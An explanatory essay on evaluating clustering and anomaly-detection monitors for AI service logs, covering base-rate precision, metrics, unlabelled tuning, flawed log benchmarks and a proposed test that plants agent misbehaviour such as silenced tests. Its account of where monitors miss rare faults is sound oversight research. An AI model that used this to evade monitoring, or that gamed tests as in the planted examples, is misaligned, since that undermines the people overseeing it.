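One study compared k-means clustering with the researchers' own detector, RUAD, on ten months of sensor readings from the 980 computers, or nodes, of an Italian supercomputer. For each node, k-means grouped the readings from roughly the first eight months. The researchers then used labels to calculate what share of each cluster was anomalous, and used that share to score every later reading that fell in the cluster. This method had an AUC of 0.548, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance, while RUAD reached 0.767. RUAD is a neural network that learns to reproduce the latest reading in a short sequence,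 so its training needs no labels. It flags the readings that it reproduces badly.

The poor result may have come more from scarce labels than from clustering. Only 0.035% of the readings were anomalous, or about four per node in ten months. On many nodes, some or all clusters probably contained no labelled anomaly and so received a score of zero.

One reply to the objection is that a scoring rule can replace the labels with an assumption. In *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) scored each record by its distance from the nearest k-means centre, which assumes that anomalies lie far from ordinary clusters. The AUC averaged 0.649 across seven log datasets, but half of the tests used training data from which the researchers had removed the anomalies. The four detectors they tried averaged an AUC of 0.702 with this clean training data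 and 0.538 when the anomalies were left in. One of the four can't work on contaminated data, which lowers the second figure somewhat.

A reviewer can also judge the clusters after the algorithm has formed them. If a million sessions fall into 1,000 clusters, reading five from each means reading 5,000 in total. This is still labelling, but on a manageable scale. It works when misbehaviour makes up much of a cluster. If only 1% of a cluster is misbehaviour, five random sessions have about a 5% chance of including any.

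### Why most alarms are false

When misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 sessions are bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 9 bad sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged sessions is bad.

In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of misbehaviour caught and $f$ the share of harmless sessions flagged, then the share of flags that are right, called precision, is

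$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The same detector gives very different results at different base rates:

| Share of sessions that are bad | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 91% |

At the lowest base rate, a reviewer who read 100 flagged sessions a day would find a bad one about every 11 days. That is still 90 times as productive as reading sessions at random. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%. By a standard rule, a detector that flags none of $n$ harmless sessions has a false-alarm rate below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence, so confirming a rate that low would take about 330,000 sessions known to be harmless.

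Precision depends on how common anomalies are, so precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision on a live service. In the public log datasets that *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) lists, the share of anomalous sequences ranges from 0.1% to 88%, depending on the dataset and on how researchers split the log into sequences.

### What each measure leaves out

Which detector scores better can depend on the measure used. Suppose two detectors rank the same million sessions, ten of which are bad. Detector A ranks 9,000 harmless sessions first, followed by all ten bad ones. Detector B ranks five bad sessions first and places the other five at random positions in the ranking.

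| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Precision among the top 1,000 | 0% | 0.5% |
| Detection when 1% of harmless sessions are flagged | 100% | about 50% |
| Rank of the first bad session | 9,001 | 1 |

If reviewers can read only 1,000 sessions, A is useless and B finds half of the misbehaviour. AUC does not reflect this difference because it averages over the whole ranking, so placing a bad session behind 9,000 harmless ones lowers it by less than 0.01.

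Precision among the top $k$ sessions matches the reviewers' workload more closely, but the result depends on $k$. If reviewers could read 10,000 sessions, A would find all ten bad ones and B would probably still find only five. With only ten bad sessions to find, precision in a list of 1,000 can't exceed 1%. Ten copies of one trick also score the same as ten different faults.

Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate can change abruptly with the rate chosen. At 0.5% instead of 1%, A would catch nothing. The measure also leaves out the base rate, so a tester needs the precision formula to work out what fraction of alarms would be correct.

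The rank of the first confirmed case, which Zhong and colleagues used for Hodoscope, shows how quickly a reviewer would learn that a problem exists. In a random order, the reviewer would reach the first of the ten bad sessions after about 91,000 sessions on average. But the measure ignores everything after the first case, so B would still have a rank of 1 if it missed the other nine.

Tied scores need care, especially with clustering, where a rule based on cluster size gives every session in a cluster the same score. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, report precision and detection for reviewers who can read 1% or 5% of the data. When the limit falls within a tied group, they count the share of its anomalies that a random choice would include on average. If reviewers can read only 100 sessions from a tied group of 400, a quarter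 of the group's anomalies count as found.

### Choosing settings without labels

Before a clustering monitor can run, someone must choose the embedding, the number of clusters or their minimum size, and the alarm threshold. The threshold is the easiest to choose because it can be based on how many sessions reviewers can read. If they can read 500 a month, the program flags the 500 with the highest scores. The other settings have no such natural value, and they can greatly affect performance. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a tenfold difference in the performance of local outlier factor from changing only the number of neighbours, and a 37-fold difference between settings of one neural network.

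Researchers often use labels to choose the settings of a method they call unsupervised. Molan and colleagues chose their network's structure by its AUC on labelled test data from 50 nodes, then left those nodes out of the reported results. Nyyssölä and colleagues searched for the threshold with the best F1 score, which they acknowledge is impossible without labels. Zhong and colleagues searched in the same way for the minimum cluster size of the HDBSCAN baseline that they compared with Hodoscope. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) states that detectors tuned in this way "are not truly unsupervised". Such scores show what a method could do with the right settings, so an operator without labels should expect worse results.

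An operator can instead use an internal index, which measures the quality of a result from the data alone. The silhouette score, which Molan and colleagues used to choose the number of clusters, compares a record's average distance $a$ from the other records in its cluster with its average distance $b$ from those in the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The score is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. But like mutual information, it mostly reflects the bulk of the data. Ten bad sessions among a million could change the average by at most 0.00002 through their own scores, so an analyst can't use it to tell whether those sessions are in the right cluster.

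Other indices are computed directly from a detector's anomaly scores. The Xie-Beni index splits the scores into the highest $m$ and the rest, then divides the spread within the two groups by the squared distance between their averages. A low value is supposed to indicate a good detector. But a detector that gave $m$ random records a score of 1 and all the others 0 would get a perfect index of 0, because neither group would have any spread.

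A stability check repeats the analysis with a different random start, sample or setting to see whether the result changes. An unstable result is a reason for distrust, since a cluster that vanishes on the next run may reflect only where k-means started. Stability is weaker evidence in a result's favour, because a program that sorts sessions by language may do so every time. It is also a poor test for rare groups, since if all ten bad sessions in a million moved to a different cluster between runs, only 0.001% of the cluster assignments would change.

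*A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such methods can pick a good detector. The study ran 297 detectors, made from eight algorithms with various settings, on 39 datasets, and used labels only to score the choices. The table gives average precision, which is the mean of the precision measured at each anomaly's position in the ranking.

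| How the detector was chosen | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.342 |
| By the Xie-Beni index | 0.354 |
| By how easily its outliers separate from other records | 0.335 |
| By stability across settings (best version) | 0.384 |
| By agreement with the other detectors (best version) | 0.404 |
| Always an isolation forest, with random settings | 0.399 |

The indices computed for each detector separately did no better than a random choice, even though the researchers gave the cluster-quality indices the true number of outliers. The separability index took more than 16 days to run on the largest dataset. Stability and agreement beat a random choice but did not beat an isolation forest, which scores each record by how few random splits separate it from the rest. Combining the detectors' rankings was not significantly better than choosing one detector.

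The isolation forest is therefore a sensible default, but some other algorithm beat it on 28 of the 39 datasets, and it performed about as well as the 84th best of the 297 detectors on each dataset. Agreement among candidates can also mislead. If they all use the same embedding, and that embedding omits what made the billing edit wrong, they can agree and still miss it.

Later work has not solved the problem. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) still calls the choice of detectors without labels "an open problem" and mentions a failed attempt to make that choice for machine sounds. Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues had more success in *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (2025), where their metric, ARGOS, reliably picked the most sensitive detector in several particle physics applications. However, they tested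 it on classifiers trained with weak supervision, so the result may not carry over to clustering a single unlabelled log.

### Planting known cases

The most direct way to tune a detector is to add misbehaviour to the log and see which settings find it. *ClusterLog* (2023), which clusters software logs, created its test data in a similar way. It injected faults into a file system, treated the log from before the faults as normal and had experts label the log from after them.

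Planting cases of misbehaviour is an easy way to get labels, but only for faults that somebody has thought of. Detector settings that find silenced tests may be poor at finding leaked passwords. An operator can check for this by tuning on some kinds of misbehaviour and testing on others.

The number of planted cases limits how precisely a test can measure the detection rate. If a detector finds 18 of 20, the estimated rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. If it finds 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%. But 200 copies of one trick in a single log could form a dense cluster that the real misbehaviour would never form, which would make the test invalid. Planting ten in each of 20 copies of the log keeps them rare.

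### What went wrong with log benchmarks

Public benchmarks for detecting anomalies in software logs have existed for years, and anyone building one for AI systems can learn from their faults. Two of the most popular are HDFS, from a distributed file system, and BGL, from a supercomputer.

Xiao and colleagues found that the 575,061 sessions in HDFS contain only 589 different combinations of event counts. If a researcher splits the sessions at random into training and test sets, 99.95% of the test sessions have the same counts as some training session. For BGL the figure is 88%. A detector can then score well by memorising the training sessions.

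To measure the effect, Xiao and colleagues kept HDFS sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split. For BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest. The table gives the average precision of five detectors, all trained with labels. Three used only event counts. The LSTM, a small neural network, used the order of events, and the last used the words in the messages.

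| Detector | HDFS, random split | HDFS, new patterns | BGL, random split | BGL, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Counts, random forest | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
| Counts, boosted trees | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Event order, LSTM | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Message words, boosted trees | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

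Nearly every detector looks excellent on random splits, but stricter splits lower the scores and change the ranking. On HDFS, logistic regression, the simplest model, rose from below the leading detectors to first place. All three count models beat the LSTM on both strict tests, and on HDFS the LSTM took 309 seconds to train while the boosted trees took 3.8. These results don't prove that neural networks are inferior, because the HDFS results varied widely between splits and a larger network might have done better. Even so, a complicated detector should have to beat a simple count to justify its complexity. HDFS is an especially weak test of whether complexity helps, since Nyyssölä and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple rule based on sequence length detected its anomalies well.

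Testing on one later period isn't enough either. Xiao and colleagues tested detectors on four successive periods of BGL. Boosted trees that used counts beat those that used words in the first period (0.902 against 0.838) but lost in the other three. The word-based detector's score also ranged from 0.617 to 0.741 when only the program that turns raw messages into event types changed.

Shuffling seems to matter less for detectors that don't learn from labels. Nyyssölä and colleagues found that their unsupervised detectors had an average AUC of 0.617 with shuffled data and 0.625 with data in time order, while a decision tree trained on labels benefited from shuffling. But they didn't separate repeated patterns as Xiao and colleagues did, so repetition could still make their unsupervised detectors look better than they are.

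Their study also shows that a result on one dataset is weak evidence about another. On each of the seven datasets, they tested every combination of four detectors, three ways of representing the text and eight ways of preparing the data. No combination was best on every dataset. A detector that only counts terms absent from its training data had the highest average AUC, 0.662. It did very well on some supercomputer logs once the training data were clean, but badly on a set of microservice logs, where the lines that indicate anomalies also appear in normal runs, though less often. Average AUC by dataset ranged from 0.845 on HDFS to 0.466 on Spirit, another supercomputer log.

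The score on Spirit is low because two thirds of its lines are labelled anomalous, so a detector that treats rare lines as suspicious flags the normal ones instead. Another dataset, Hadoop, has only 54 sequences, 43 of them anomalous. Neither dataset resembles a service in which a few sessions in a million are bad.

### A sound test for AI logs

Nobody appears to have published a test that plants misbehaviour in real AI traffic at realistic rates and checks whether a clustering monitor finds it. A sound test would start with several months of logs from a live service, keeping their original order, repetition, odd users and software releases. Simulated traffic would probably leave out much of the harmless variety that causes false alarms.

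The testers would then have agents misbehave on copies of real tasks, for example by silencing a failing test, and add these sessions to the log. The planted sessions may differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the misbehaviour, such as their timestamps or the style of the simulated user. To check, the testers should produce honest sessions by the same procedure and plant those too. If the monitor ranks the honest planted sessions as high as the misbehaving ones, it is detecting signs of planting rather than misbehaviour.

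The test data should contain misbehaviour at several known rates, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sessions per million, because methods that rely on dense groups may work only at the higher rates. At each rate, one version of the test should repeat a single kind of misbehaviour and another should mix many kinds.

The testers would choose every setting using the first few months of data, then keep the settings unchanged and report results for each later month separately. The later months should include at least one new version of the AI system. Some kinds of misbehaviour should appear only in these months, so that nobody can tune the monitor to find them.

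All methods would get the same review budget, say 500 sessions from each million. The minimum standard is a random sample of that size, whose results are easy to calculate:

| Bad sessions per million | Expected number in a random 500 | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99% |

At the highest rate, reading at random will almost certainly reveal the problem, so a monitor would be worth running only if it found many more cases or more kinds of fault.

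A language-model judge is a harder baseline to beat. It would score each session for misbehaviour, and reviewers would read the 500 sessions with the highest scores. The judge's instructions should be general, such as to look for anything the user would object to, and should not describe the planted faults. The judge should cost about as much to run as the clustering method, including the summaries that clustering requires. Testers should compare the totals and also count the cases that clustering finds and the judge misses, since clustering could be worth running alongside a judge even if it does worse overall.

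Reviewers have to read what each method flags, because real traffic may contain misbehaviour that nobody planted and a method shouldn't lose credit for finding it. To validate a scanner, Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding its output from the people who label the transcripts. Here, that means mixing every method's flagged sessions with the random sample and not telling reviewers where any session came from.

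Dubois and colleagues also advise checking a sample of what a scanner did not flag. This can rule out common faults but not rare ones. If reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged sessions and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged sessions was bad. A log of a million sessions could still contain nearly 1,000 undetected bad ones.
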